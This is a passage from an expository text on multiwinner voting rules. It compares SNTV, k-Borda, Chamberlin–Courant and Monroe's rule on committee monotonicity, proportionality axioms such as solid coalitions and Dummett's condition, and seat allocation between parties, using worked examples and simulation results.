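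Black's argument does not justify all such failures. In the three-candidate Bloc election, {b, c} replaces a, but it represents the voters worse than {a, b} or {a, c} by the ℓ1-CC score, with 6 points against 7. The three candidates have equal Borda scores, so b and c are no stronger than a by that measure. They win because each voter now supports two candidates instead of one. Kamwa (2013), in *The increasing committee size paradox with small number of candidates*, links the paradox to this kind of ballot, on which voters cast as many votes as there are seats.

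Adding a seat under STV can make a previous winner lose, because it lowers the number of votes a candidate needs, which can change who is eliminated. *Paradoxical oddities in two multiwinner elections from Scotland* identifies the 2017 council election in Buckie, in the Moray council area, as the most extreme case of this yet observed in a real election.

There is little dispute that a rule for choosing a shortlist should be committee monotone. Salvador Barberà and Danilo Coelho argued for this in 2008, and Elkind and colleagues agree. In their survey, Faliszewski and colleagues call committee monotonicity the main principle for elections based on excellence. This counts against ℓ1-CC as a shortlisting rule and in favour of k-Borda. SNTV is also committee monotone, but that doesn't show that counting only first places is a good way to judge applicants.

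Even on a shortlist, committee monotonicity can conflict with majority rule. Barberà and Coelho considered rules that elect, whenever possible, a committee in which every member wins or ties a head-to-head majority vote against every outsider. They found an election where the only such pair and the only such trio share no members, so none of these rules is committee monotone. *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (2017) shows that the conflict disappears if members must win these votes outright. Suppose x were on such a committee of two but not on one of three. The trio would have some member y who is not in the pair. A majority would then have to prefer x to y, since x is in the pair and y is not, and a majority would have to prefer y to x, since y is in the trio and x is not, which is impossible. The conflict therefore requires exact ties, which cannot occur with an odd number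 of voters and complete rankings.

For parliaments and film selections, Elkind and colleagues think that insisting on committee monotonicity may prevent a truly representative choice. An airline with room for exactly twenty films, for example, does not need to know which nineteen it would have chosen. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) takes a similar view of approval ballots. It says that committee-monotone rules are typically less proportional, though nobody had proved this in general, and that it may be better to do without the property unless the application requires it.

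Aziz and colleagues accept that the property makes committees less representative, but argue that many applications need both representation and this property. A lecturer who lets students vote on topics may expect to cover six and then find time for eight. A hotel website that shows ten varied suggestions should not withdraw any of them when the user asks for ten more. In both cases, people see the smaller selection before anyone knows how large the final one will be.

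Some rules never drop a winner when the committee grows and still guarantee seats to large groups of voters who put the same candidates at the top. One method starts with all m candidates and uses an ordinary rule such as STV to keep m − 1 of them, then m − 2 of those, and so on. If it uses ℓ1-CC in the four-ballot election, {a, b} remains when two candidates are left, and a and b then tie for the single seat. The method finds the best pair but can never elect c, the best single winner. Greedy-CC, which is committee monotone because it adds one member at a time, elects c first and has to keep c in the pair. A city that must build its first fire station before it knows whether it can afford a second has the same choice between the best single site and a site from the best pair.

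## Which groups of voters are guaranteed a seat

Committee monotonicity guarantees that candidates keep their seats when the committee grows. An axiom can also give voters a guarantee, by requiring the committee to include the candidates they like best if enough of them agree on who those are. Elkind and colleagues start from a condition they credit to the philosopher Michael Dummett, who discussed it in 1984.

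With n voters and k seats, there are n/k voters per seat. Suppose at least ℓn/k voters, where ℓ is a whole number from 1 to k, all rank the same ℓ candidates in their top ℓ places, in any order. The condition requires all ℓ of those candidates to win. For example, with nine voters and three seats, if six voters all rank a and b in their top two places, both a and b must win.

None of the three rules satisfies this condition. Suppose six voters rank a first and b second, two rank c first, and one ranks d first. SNTV elects a, c and d, because no voter ranks b first. The six could have elected both a and b by agreeing before the vote that three of them would rank b first. k-Borda and ℓ1-CC fail the condition even for ℓ = 1.

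### What Dummett asked for

Aziz and Lee (2017), in *The Expanding Approvals Rule*, point out that Dummett's condition is stronger than this because it also covers groups that agree on a longer list of candidates. If ℓn/k voters rank the same five candidates above all others, at least ℓ of the five must win, or all five if ℓ is larger than five. *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* (2023) explains that a group's share of the seats should match its share of the voters, rounded down to a whole number of seats.

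The two versions differ when a group of voters prefers the same set of candidates to all others but disagrees about which of them is best. Suppose nine voters are filling three seats, so a group of three is large enough to be guaranteed one. Three voters rank p, q and r above everyone else, each with a different favourite, and the other six give x, y and z two first places each. Dummett's version requires p, q or r to win a seat. The weaker version requires nothing, because the three voters have no common first choice. SNTV elects x, y and z.

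Dummett wanted the stronger version because he thought a minority should not have to coordinate its votes to get its share. STV satisfies it because the rule eliminates weak candidates and transfers their votes to others, as Janson (2018) explains in *Thresholds quantifying proportionality criteria for election methods*. SNTV has no such step, but under STV, p, q and r would drop out here until one of them had all three votes, which is enough for a seat.

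Janson also corrects the history, noting that Dummett gave the condition no name and measured groups by the STV quota, just over n/(k + 1), rather than by n/k. Aziz and colleagues also use the lower number. With 100 voters and four seats, a group needs 21 voters to claim a seat under the lower number, instead of 25.

Both versions require exact agreement. If one of six voters who back a and b ranks c between them, the six no longer count as a group for that pair. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) proposes a guarantee for groups that largely agree. Such a group loses one guaranteed seat for each outside candidate who disrupts the agreement, and the paper proves that this loss is unavoidable if the guarantee must hold for all groups at once.

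### Simpler properties

Few rules satisfy Dummett's condition, so Elkind and colleagues mostly test rules against simpler ones.

| Property | Voters who agree | What they must get | SNTV | k-Borda | ℓ1-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid coalitions | n/k voters with the same first choice | that candidate | yes | no | no |
| Consensus committee | all voters, split about evenly among k favourites | exactly those k | yes | no | yes |
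| Strong unanimity | all voters, with the same k candidates on top | exactly those k | no | yes | no |
| Weak unanimity | all voters, with the same k candidates on top | those k, perhaps in a tie | yes | yes | yes |
| Fixed majority | more than half the voters, with the same k candidates on top | exactly those k | no | no | no |

SNTV has the solid coalitions property. If at least n/k voters rank c first and a winning committee leaves c out, each of its k members must have at least as many first places as c. These k members and c would then have at least n/k first places each, or at least n + n/k in total. But n voters have only n first places, so no winning committee can leave c out. The same argument works for any candidate with more than n/(k + 1) first places, so SNTV guarantees slightly more than the property requires.

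ℓ1-CC fails in an election that Elkind and colleagues construct with nine voters, seven candidates and three seats. The last two columns show the position of each voter's representative.

| Number of voters | Ranking | Committee {a, b, c} | Committee {a, b, d} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a, e, d, f, g, b, c | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | b, f, d, e, g, a, c | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | c, g, d, e, f, a, b | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | d, a, e, f, g, b, c | 2 | 1 |
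| 1 | d, b, e, f, g, a, c | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | d, c, e, f, g, a, b | 2 | 1 |
| Sum over all nine voters | | 12 | 13 |

A third of the voters rank d first, more than rank anyone else first, so the solid coalitions property requires d to win a seat. But ℓ1-CC picks the committee with the lowest sum of positions, which is {a, b, c}. Electing d gives its three supporters their first choice and the other six voters at least their third, for a sum of 21. Each of the two remaining seats can help only one of the three pairs in the top half of the table and lowers the sum by at most 4, so no committee with d gets below 13.

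Leaving out d moves three voters down one place each, while including d moves two voters down two places each, because one of the pairs loses its first choice. Monroe's rule and ℓmin-CC also leave out d, since {a, b, c} gives each member three voters to represent and every voter at least her second choice.

k-Borda does elect d here, along with e and f, whom nobody ranks first. In other elections it turns away far more popular favourites. Take twelve voters, ten candidates and three seats. Nine voters rank c first, with x, y and z in the next three places, and three voters have x, y and z in their top three places and c last. Within each group, let x, y and z take turns in the three places so that they do equally well. Then c has 9 · 9 = 81 points, while x, y and z each have 63 from the nine voters and 24 from the other three, a total of 87. Three quarters of the voters rank c first, and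 c is not among the three winners.

### When the favourites fill the committee exactly

Under the consensus committee property, if k candidates receive all the first places and each is the favourite of n/k voters, rounded up or down, those k candidates must be the only winning committee. Elkind and colleagues regard this property as fundamental for proportional representation.

SNTV satisfies it when there are at least k voters, because each of the k candidates then has at least one first place and no other candidate has any. ℓ1-CC satisfies it because this committee includes every voter's favourite, and any other committee leaves out somebody's favourite. Neither argument depends on the even split. If 96 of 100 voters rank a first and the other four voters have four other favourites, both rules fill five seats with those five candidates. This matters a good deal when the candidates belong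 to parties of unequal size.

k-Borda can fail with only two voters. Suppose one ranks b, c, d, a, the other ranks a, c, d, b, and there are two seats. The committee should be {a, b}, but a and b have 3 points each and c has 2 + 2 = 4. k-Borda therefore elects c and one of the two favourites, so the other voter gets only her second choice. This also violates solid coalitions, since n/k is 1. Greedy-CC fails on the same ballots because it chooses c first, counting c's points from both voters even though one of them will have her favourite on the committee and won't need c.

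The cause is the number of points given for second place, and Elkind and colleagues work out the limit for any separable rule. With points scaled so that last place gets 0, a rule that gives any points for second place has the consensus committee property for k seats only if first place gets more than k times as many points as second.

To see why, suppose k + 1 voters have k different first choices between them, so that one of these favourites has two first places and the others have one each. Let t be a favourite with one first place, and suppose all the other voters rank t last. Suppose also that every voter ranks second an outsider, s, whom nobody ranks first. Then t gets the points for one first place, and s gets the points for k + 1 second places. If a first place is worth at most k times as much as a second place, s beats t, so the favourites do not form the winning committee. Conversely,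 with n voters, a favourite has roughly n/k first places and an outsider has at most n second places. If a first place is worth more than k times as much as a second place, the favourite beats the outsider once there are enough voters for the rounding of n/k not to matter.

A rule that gives 10 points for first place and 3 for second therefore passes with three seats and fails with four. k-Borda gives m − 1 points for first place and m − 2 for second. With three or more candidates, the ratio is at most 2, so k-Borda fails for every committee of two or more. A representation-focused rule such as ℓ1-CC only needs first place to be worth more than second, because another candidate gains no points from voters who already have a committee member they prefer.

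### When everybody agrees

Suppose all voters rank the same k candidates in their top k places. Weak unanimity requires those candidates to be a winning committee, and strong unanimity requires them to be the only one. Every committee scoring rule satisfies the weak form, since no committee can hold better positions than 1 to k on any ballot. k-Borda also satisfies the strong form, because every voter ranks each of the k candidates above all the others, which gives each of the k more points than any other candidate.

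When every voter ranks the same candidate first, SNTV and ℓ1-CC tie all committees that include that candidate, so neither rule guarantees a seat to a unanimous second choice. For example, if every voter has the ranking a, b, c, d and there are two seats, {a, d} ties with {a, b}, although every voter ranks d last.

The problem arises only when fewer than k candidates receive first-place votes. If each of the k agreed candidates is some voter's first choice, both rules elect exactly those k. Organisers can easily avoid the problem by breaking ties by total Borda score, which always selects the agreed committee because it is always among the tied winners.

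### When a majority agrees

Under the fixed majority property, which Bernard Debord introduced in 1993, if more than half of the voters rank the same k candidates on top, those k must fill the committee. The same majority must support all k candidates. In *Multiwinner Analogues of Plurality Rule*, Faliszewski, Slinko and colleagues (2018) considered allowing a different majority for each candidate but rejected the idea. With two seats and the ballots a > b > c, a > c > b and b > c > a, each candidate is in the top two on a majority of ballots, so all three possible pairs would qualify.

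The counterexample for SNTV also shows that under k-Borda and ℓ1-CC, a majority that agrees on its top candidates can fail to elect them all. Two voters rank a, b, c, d, one voter ranks c, d, a, b, and there are two seats. The majority wants {a, b}, but all three rules elect {a, c}. Under SNTV, b loses because it has no first places. ℓ1-CC elects {a, c} because that gives every voter her favourite. Under k-Borda, a has 7 points, c has 5 and b has 4. Bloc elects {a, b}, and it always elects the candidates such a majority agrees on, because each of them gets a point from more than half of the voters and every other candidate gets points from fewer than half.

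Faliszewski and colleagues prove that, when there are at least twice as many candidates as seats, a committee scoring rule can have this property only if a voter's points depend solely on how many committee members are in her top k. k-Borda and ℓ1-CC fail this condition because their points also depend on members' exact positions. With two or more seats, SNTV fails it too, because it distinguishes first place from second. This is slightly odd because SNTV looks like the natural extension of plurality voting, which is the only single-winner scoring rule that always elects a candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first.

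Janson shows that solid coalitions, unanimity and fixed majority are all instances of one scheme: if a large enough group of voters ranks the same ℓ candidates on top, all ℓ are elected. For solid coalitions, ℓ is 1 and the group must contain at least 1/k of the voters. For unanimity and fixed majority, ℓ is k, so the group fills every seat, but unanimity requires all the voters while fixed majority requires just over half. *Coalitions, Stability, and Majority Jackpots* (2026) therefore treats solid coalitions as a proportional idea and fixed majority as a winner-takes-all one.

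No rule can satisfy both fixed majority and solid coalitions when there are three or more seats. Suppose there are three seats and 100 voters, of whom 60 rank a, b and c in their top three places and the other 40 rank d first. Fixed majority requires the committee {a, b, c}, but solid coalitions requires a seat for d because more than a third of the voters rank d first. Failing fixed majority is therefore not a defect in a rule for parliaments. It is more of a problem for k-Borda, because Caiata and colleagues, who count violations of these properties in simulated elections, list fixed majority among the criteria for individual excellence.

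### How serious the failure is for ℓ1-CC

Elkind and colleagues consider the solid coalitions property desirable but not crucial, even for parliaments, because a voter may be well represented without her first choice. For example, in their nine-voter election, the three voters who rank d first each get their second choice out of seven candidates instead. Electing d would have left two other voters with their third choice.

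But the group that loses its favourite can be much larger. Here is an election with ten voters, two seats and twelve candidates, nine of them called f₁ to f₉.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 8 | c, a, b, f₁, …, f₉ |
| 1 | a, f₁, …, f₉, c, b |
| 1 | b, f₉, …, f₁, c, a |

ℓ1-CC elects {a, b}. That committee moves eight voters down one place each and gives the other two their favourites, for a total dissatisfaction of 8. If c has a seat, the last two voters must share the other one. Their tastes are so opposed that any choice costs them ten places between them. So ℓ1-CC rejects a candidate whom 80% of the voters rank first. SNTV and k-Borda both elect c.

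ℓ1-CC does guarantee a seat to a candidate whom more than a share 1 − k/m of the voters rank first. Suppose a committee leaves out such a candidate, c. Replace the member who represents the fewest of the voters who don't rank c first. Each of c's supporters gains at least one point. At most a fraction 1/k of the other voters lose their representative, and each of them loses at most m − k points, because some member of a k-member committee must be in position m − k + 1 or better. If c's share is above 1 − k/m, the gains outweigh the losses. With two seats and twelve candidates that means more than 83% of the voters, whereas under SNTV more than a third is enough. Adding candidates makes the ℓ1-CC guarantee weaker and leaves the SNTV one unchanged.

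Whether eight small losses are better than two large ones depends on whether the steps between ranks are equal, as Borda points assume. The result may be fine for an airline if the eight passengers like film a nearly as much as film c. The number n/k is also not important when the aim is diversity. The property is a poor fit for a shortlist, because a department with five interview places would have to invite an applicant whom a fifth of its members rank first and everyone else ranks last.

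The failure matters more in a parliament, where n/k voters are exactly enough to deserve a member and the candidate they all rank first is the obvious choice. Rank-JR, the standard of fair representation that Aziz and colleagues use, includes the solid coalitions property as the case r = 1, so ℓ1-CC fails Rank-JR too. A rule can assign a representative to each voter and still have the solid coalitions property. Elkind and colleagues prove that Greedy-Monroe, an approximation of Monroe's rule, does. It fills one seat at a time, each time choosing a candidate together with the roughly n/k voters who like that candidate best, and then sets those voters aside. In the nine-voter election it gives the first seat to d.

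## How seats are divided between parties of unequal size

The solid coalitions property guarantees a seat to a candidate whom n/k voters rank first, but it doesn't determine how many seats a party should get if 60% of voters support it. In a proportional parliament, the party would get about 60% of the seats. In a film selection, the 60% need a second film only if the first leaves some of them dissatisfied. SNTV, k-Borda and ℓ1-CC don't use party labels, so the number of seats each party gets depends on how voters rank individual candidates.

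### A 60/40 electorate

The example in this subsection is our own calculation. Party P has 60% of the voters and party Q has 40%. Each runs five candidates for five seats, and every voter ranks all of her own party's candidates above all of the other party's.

Suppose first that voters disagree as much as possible about the candidates within each party, so that all orders of each party's five candidates are equally common. Per 100 voters, each P candidate gets 12 first places and each Q candidate gets 8, so SNTV gives P all five seats.

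k-Borda does the same. A candidate's average position is 3 among her own party's supporters and 8 among the other party's, which is worth 7 and 2 points. Each P candidate gets 60·7 + 40·2 = 500 points, and each Q candidate gets 40·7 + 60·2 = 400.

The ℓ1-CC result depends on how high voters rank the best member their party has on the committee. If a party wins x seats, that member's average position is 6/(x + 1). This is because the x members divide the party's other 5 − x candidates into x + 1 groups in each ranking: those above the best member, those between one member and the next, and those below the last. The groups are equally large on average, so an average of (5 − x)/(x + 1) candidates rank above the best member. A voter whose party wins no seats has a representative in sixth place or lower.

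| Seats for P and Q | Positions, P's 60 voters | Positions, Q's 40 voters | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 60 · 1 = 60 | 40 · 6 = 240 | 300 |
| 4–1 | 60 · 1.2 = 72 | 40 · 3 = 120 | 192 |
| 3–2 | 60 · 1.5 = 90 | 40 · 2 = 80 | **170** |
| 2–3 | 60 · 2 = 120 | 40 · 1.5 = 60 | 180 |
| 1–4 | 60 · 3 = 180 | 40 · 1.2 = 48 | 228 |
| 0–5 | 60 · 6 = 360 | 40 · 1 = 40 | 400 |

ℓ1-CC picks the lowest sum, which is the 3–2 split, so here it is the only one of the three rules that divides the seats in line with the votes.

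Now suppose that all voters agree on the order within each party, p₁ to p₅ and q₁ to q₅, and differ only in which party they put first. SNTV elects p₁ with 60 first places and q₁ with 40, and the other eight candidates tie at zero. ℓ1-CC also elects p₁ and q₁. Every voter ranks one of them first, so no further member can improve the committee's score. Under both rules, the other three seats depend on how the organisers break ties, and a committee with one member from P and four from Q scores as well as any other.

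k-Borda settles every seat in this case. P's candidates get 700, 600, 500, 400 and 300 points, and Q's get 600, 500, 400, 300 and 200. The top five are p₁, p₂, p₃, q₁ and q₂, a 3–2 split. But this depends on the length of the party lists. If each party runs 25 candidates for the same five seats, P wins all five, because longer lists widen the gap in points between the parties while the gap between one candidate and the next stays the same.

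The two cases show that ℓ1-CC gives a party a second seat only because its supporters disagree about who their best candidate is. A party's size makes that disagreement count for more. In a third case, P's supporters agree on one order of P's candidates, while Q's supporters are evenly divided over Q's. Electing p₁ satisfies all of P's voters completely, so every other seat is more useful to Q's voters. The sum is 60 + 48 = 108 if P gets one seat and Q four, and 60 + 60 = 120 if P gets two and Q three. ℓ1-CC chooses the lower sum and so gives four seats to the party with 40% of the votes. SNTV does too, since p₁ takes all of P's first places and each Q candidate has eight.

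### Why large parties fall short in large committees

ℓ1-CC is not proportional in general when voters are divided within their parties, although the 3–2 split in the first case may look proportional. The disproportion is visible with a larger committee.

Let each party run t candidates, with all internal orders equally common. The average position of the best member is then (t + 1)/(x + 1). If party i has vᵢ voters and wins xᵢ seats, at least one, the sum that ℓ1-CC minimises is

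(t + 1) · Σᵢ vᵢ/(xᵢ + 1).

The factor t + 1 is the same for every party, so the length of the lists has no effect as long as it is equal. Leaving that factor out, one more seat for party i lowers the sum by

vᵢ/(xᵢ + 1) − vᵢ/(xᵢ + 2) = vᵢ/((xᵢ + 1)(xᵢ + 2)).

Each party's gain shrinks with every seat it receives, so handing out seats one at a time, each to the party with the largest gain, produces the best division. Once each party has one seat, P would gain 60/6 = 10 from a second and Q would gain 40/6 ≈ 6.7, so P gets the third seat. P would then gain only 60/12 = 5 from another, so Q gets the fourth. The fifth goes to P, because its gain of 5 is larger than Q's next gain of 40/12 ≈ 3.3.

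At the best division, moving a seat from one party to another cannot help, so the gains must be about equal. If seats could be fractions, this would mean that vᵢ/(xᵢ + 1)² is the same for all parties. Seats plus one therefore grow with the square root of party size. With k seats and r parties,

xᵢ + 1 ≈ (k + r) · √vᵢ / Σⱼ √vⱼ.

A party four times as large as another gets roughly twice as many seats in a big committee. For the 60/40 electorate, 100 seats divide 55–45. If the parties have 90% and 10% of the votes, the seats divide 75–25.

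In small committees, the "plus one" favours the large party and offsets the effect of the square root. Before rounding, the formula gives P about 60% of two seats, 57% of five and 55% of a hundred. With more parties, the shortfall begins at a larger committee size. If P and Q each split into two equal parties, the larger parties get their exact share at about four seats instead of two.

With three parties, the effect can leave a party that won a majority of the votes with a minority of the seats. Parties with 60%, 20% and 20% of the votes get 47, 27 and 26 of 100 seats, so the two smaller parties can together outvote the largest. The weighted votes that Chamberlin and Courant proposed would give the largest party 60% of the voting power in the assembly.

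Some theorists want smaller groups to have more seats per voter than larger ones, which is called degressive proportionality. The argument for it, given by Brill, Laslier and Skowron (2016) in *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods*, is that where a simple majority decides everything, a united group with 51% of the seats already has more than a fair share of power. They note that the European Parliament, which combines countries of very different sizes, follows this pattern. They also construct a rule for approval ballots that guarantees each party at least its share under Lionel Penrose's square-root formula, rounded down. The rule counts a voter's first approved member as 1, the second as 1/4, the third as 1/9 and so on. The gains under ℓ1-CC in the derivation above (1/2, 1/6, 1/12) follow nearly the same pattern from the second seat on.

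This is a weak defence of ℓ1-CC, though. The square root appears only if each party's supporters are evenly divided among its candidates, and the 1–4 split shows how much the result can change when one party is more united than another. A parliament that wants degressive proportionality can instead write a formula for it into law.

### Simulated party elections

Real supporters of a party fall somewhere between complete agreement and an even split. Boratyn and Stolicki simulated elections with such supporters in a study that appeared in February 2026. They placed parties at random on a line or in a square, scattered each party's candidates around its position, and had voters rank candidates by distance. They ran elections with 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 parties and with 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 24 seats per district. For each combination they generated 256 elections of 32 to 128 districts. Each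 district had 1,024 voters, and each party ran as many candidates as the district had seats. Voters in the same district leaned in the same direction.

Rankings contain no party votes, so the study needs a substitute. It uses a party's share of all the points that voters hand out under the rule's own scoring vector, ψᵢ, and compares it with the party's share of the seats, sᵢ. The main measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

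Σᵢ ψᵢ ln(ψᵢ/sᵢ),

which is 0 when the two shares match for every party. The study also records how many seats the largest and smallest parties gain or lose, and whether the "effective number of parties" falls between points and seats. This number is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, so a 60/40 division counts as about 1.9 parties.

k-Borda was usually the least proportional of the six rules tested. It favoured the larger parties and strongly concentrated the seats, and the size of the committee seemed to make no difference. The 60/40 example suggests a reason. A party's candidates stand close together in most rankings and so have similar Borda scores, and a party that runs as many candidates as there are seats can fill all of them, whether there are four or twenty-four.

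With many parties, ℓ1-CC could be almost as proportional as the best rule in the study, a version of Proportional Approval Voting in which a voter's first, second and third committee members among her top k count 1, 1/2 and 1/3. With few parties and many seats, it could be far from proportional. As committees grew, ℓ1-CC became more proportional up to a certain size, which varied with the number of parties, and then less so. The square-root formula also gives large parties their proportional share of seats at a certain committee size, which rises with the number of parties.

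Boratyn and Stolicki contradict themselves on who gains in those large committees. They say in their introduction that ℓ1-CC can be highly biased towards small parties, but in their discussion that the seats become more concentrated. This may be partly because a party's support can be measured in votes or in Borda points. In the 90/10 electorate with 100 seats and 100 candidates per party, ℓ1-CC gives the large party 75 seats. This favours the small party when compared with the large party's 90% of the votes, but favours the large party when compared with its 70% of the Borda points. The large party's share of the points is lower than its share of the votes because each party's supporters also give points to the other party's candidates.

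The study judges SNTV by shares of first places and ℓ1-CC by shares of Borda points, so its scores for the two rules are not directly comparable. Boratyn and Stolicki point out that one can judge every rule by the same scoring vector, which would be the better test for a parliament.

SNTV did well by its own standard, and in large committees it favoured smaller parties, the opposite of the 5–0 sweep above. That sweep requires P's voters to spread evenly over P's candidates. If too many of them vote for a favourite, the votes she doesn't need do not help the party's other candidates, so under SNTV a party has to decide strategically how many candidates to run. *Proportionality in Practice* (2025) tested voting rules on ballots from Scottish council elections. Because large groups of voters with the same top candidates hardly occur in real elections, the study relaxed the size requirements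 in several proportionality axioms and measured how close each rule came. SNTV also did well here in most cases, although it does not guarantee proportionality. However, the ballots came from STV elections, and parties might nominate differently under SNTV.

### Monroe's rule

Monroe's rule, which keeps the Borda points of ℓ1-CC but requires members to represent equal numbers of voters, makes the division of seats depend on numbers again. If Φ⁻¹(c) is the set of voters whom member c represents, the condition is

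⌊n/k⌋ ≤ |Φ⁻¹(c)| ≤ ⌈n/k⌉.

In the 60/40 electorate with five seats, Monroe's rule requires each member to represent 20 of every 100 voters, so it gives a 3–2 split in all three cases, however united or divided the parties are. With 100 seats and evenly divided supporters, it gives 60–40. A 55–45 split would assign five of every 100 voters, all supporters of P, to a representative from Q, whom they rank below every candidate of their own party. ℓ1-CC can choose that split because it lets P's 55 members represent all 60 of P's supporters.

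Brill and colleagues prove a general version for approval ballots on which each voter approves all the candidates of one party and no others. If the number of voters n is a multiple of the number of seats k, Monroe's rule allocates the seats by the largest remainder method, which Alexander Hamilton proposed in 1792 for the US House of Representatives. Each party first gets one seat for every full n/k votes, and the remaining seats go to the parties with the most votes left over. This follows because a party with x seats can satisfy at most x · n/k of its own voters. Each seat adds n/k satisfied voters as long as the party has that many still unsatisfied, and the next seat adds only the voters left over.

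On the same ballots, approval-based CC gives one seat to each of the k largest parties if there are more than k parties. If there are fewer, it mostly produces ties, because a second seat for a party satisfies no additional voters. Electing the k most approved candidates gives every seat to the largest party. The results of approval-based CC are close to those of ℓ1-CC with united parties, and the results of electing the most approved candidates are close to those of k-Borda with divided parties.

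### Between equal and unlimited districts

In *Between Proportionality and Diversity*, Faliszewski and Talmon (2018) regard both Monroe's rule and ℓ1-CC as extreme. They call the voters whom a member represents her virtual district, and propose a family of rules, X-BalancedCC, in which the largest district may be at most X times as large as the smallest. If the number of seats divides the number of voters evenly, X = 1 gives Monroe's rule. With no limit on the ratio of district sizes, the rule is ℓ1-CC.

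Their example has five seats and five parties, whose supporters rank the party's candidates on top in a fixed order.

| Party | Share of voters | Monroe's rule | 2-BalancedCC | ℓ1-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 11% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 6% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Voters represented by another party | | 17% | 7% | 0% |
| Largest district divided by smallest | | 1 | 2 | 72 |

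The ℓ1-CC committee would be absurd as a parliament. It is easier to defend as a set of films, but Faliszewski and Talmon think the 72% could still complain that they have only one film to choose from. Monroe's rule would disappoint party C's supporters, who get no seat although party B, which is barely larger, gets one. The compromise gives C a seat and leaves A with a majority.

A 72-fold difference is unusual, so they simulated elections with 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats. When voters and candidates were spread evenly over the same disc, the largest district under ℓ1-CC was on average 2.6 times the size of the smallest. When most voters and most candidates were in different parts of the map, the ratio was 41. It also rose when many voters shared the same ranking, from 2.0 with completely random ballots to 48 in a model where voters often copy rankings already cast. ℓ1-CC therefore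 comes close to equal districts when voters are scattered, but party size matters when voters form large blocs, and then the districts are far from equal.

Balancing the districts gives some voters a representative they like less. *Approximation Algorithms for BalancedCC Multiwinner Rules* (Brill, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with six voters, six candidates and two seats. Five voters rank a first, and the sixth ranks b first, c second and e third. All the rules elect a, but they don't all give the other seat to the same candidate.

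| Rule | Committee | Voters per member | Total Borda points from representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-CC | {a, b} | 5 and 1 | 30 |
| 2-BalancedCC | {a, c} | 4 and 2 | 28 |
| Monroe's rule | {a, e} | 3 and 3 | 25 |

As the limit tightens, the second member has to suit more of a's supporters, and the sixth voter gets her third choice instead of her first. k-Borda elects {a, d} because a's supporters also rank d highly, which leaves the sixth voter with her fifth choice.

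In Faliszewski and Talmon's simulations, requiring strict equality caused most of this loss. Voters ranked their representatives lowest under Monroe's rule, and the largest improvement came from raising X from 1 to 2. A limit of 2 still changed the committee's make-up. In one model, ℓ1-CC gave three of the ten members more than ten voters each, about 70 voters in all, while 2-BalancedCC gave seven members more than ten voters each, about 72 in all.

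How much the loss from balancing matters depends on whether voters are bound by their assignment. Suppose a university pays for k courses and each professor must attend one. Balanced districts then give classes of about equal size, and a professor assigned to her fourth choice has to attend it. In a parliament elected by secret ballot, a voter never learns which member the rule assigned to her and can turn to whichever member she likes best. Faliszewski and Talmon repeated the comparison with voters free to choose in this way, and in their preliminary results the loss from balancing was smaller.

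## Raised candidates, merged electorates and the theorems that single out the rules

Another drawback of equal districts is that, under Monroe's rule, a committee member can lose her seat because a voter ranks her higher. Elkind and colleagues show this with two seats and six ballots: a, c, d, b; c, a, d, b; b, d, c, a; d, b, a, c; d, a, c, b; and b, c, d, a. The committees {a, b} and {c, d} tie with 15 points each. Suppose the fourth voter moves a up one place, past b. Under Monroe's rule, b still represents this voter, since a already represents three voters who all rank b last. But b is now the fourth voter's third choice, so {a, b} falls to 14 points and a loses her seat.

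ℓ1-CC starts with the same tie on these ballots. When a moves up, however, a can simply become the fourth voter's representative, so {a, b} keeps its 15 points and a can still win.

### When a winner rises in a ballot

The most demanding form of monotonicity requires a winning committee to keep winning whenever one of its members moves up in a ballot. None of the ten rules that Elkind and colleagues tested satisfies it, because the member who moves up may overtake another member of the committee. In the twelve-voter election, SNTV elects {a, b}, with five first places for a, four for b and three for d. If two of b's supporters move a to the top, a has seven first places and b only two, so SNTV elects {a, d}.

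Elkind and colleagues therefore use two weaker conditions:

- Candidate monotonicity: if a member of a winning committee moves up in a ballot, she still belongs to some winning committee.
- Non-crossing monotonicity: if she moves up without passing a fellow member, the same committee still wins.

SNTV, k-Borda and ℓ1-CC all satisfy candidate monotonicity, and one argument covers every committee scoring rule. Suppose c moves up one place in one ranking, past d. Committees with both candidates or neither occupy the same positions as before, so their scores don't change. A committee with c but not d now holds a better position and cannot lose points, while a committee with d but not c holds a worse one and cannot gain any. So no committee with c loses points and no committee without c gains any. If c was on a winning committee before, some committee with c therefore still has the highest score.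 The same is true when c rises several places, because the argument applies to each step.

Greedy-CC, the fast approximation of ℓ1-CC, lacks this property. Suppose there are two seats and six voters. Three voters rank the candidates a, b, c, d, and the other three rank them b, c, d, a; c, b, d, a; and d, a, c, b, respectively. Candidates a and b tie for the highest Borda score, so Greedy-CC may start with a. It may then add c, because b and c tie for the largest increase in the committee's score, at 5 points each. But if the last voter moves c above a, then a's score falls below b's, and Greedy-CC must start with b. The best addition is then a, so c can no longer win a seat, even though the only change was that a voter ranked it higher.

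SNTV and k-Borda also satisfy non-crossing monotonicity. Suppose c belongs to a winning committee and moves up one place in one ranking, past a candidate d who is not on the committee. Under k-Borda, c gains 1 point. Under SNTV, c gains 1 point if it moves into first place and 0 otherwise. The winning committee's score rises by the same amount, since it contains c but not d. No other committee can gain more, because c is the only candidate who can gain points, so the committee still wins.

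### How ℓ1-CC can drop the riser's colleague

This argument fails for ℓ1-CC because a candidate's rise can add a point to one committee's score and nothing to another's. Elkind and colleagues give an example with ten candidates, six voters and two seats. The table shows the top four places on each ballot and the position of each voter's representative.

| Ranking | {a, b} | {a, c} | {b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|
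| a, x₁, c, b, … | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| a, x₂, d, b, … | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| b, x₃, a, c, … | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| b, x₄, d, c, … | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| c, x₅, a, b, … | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| c, x₆, d, b, … | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 11 | 11 | 11 |

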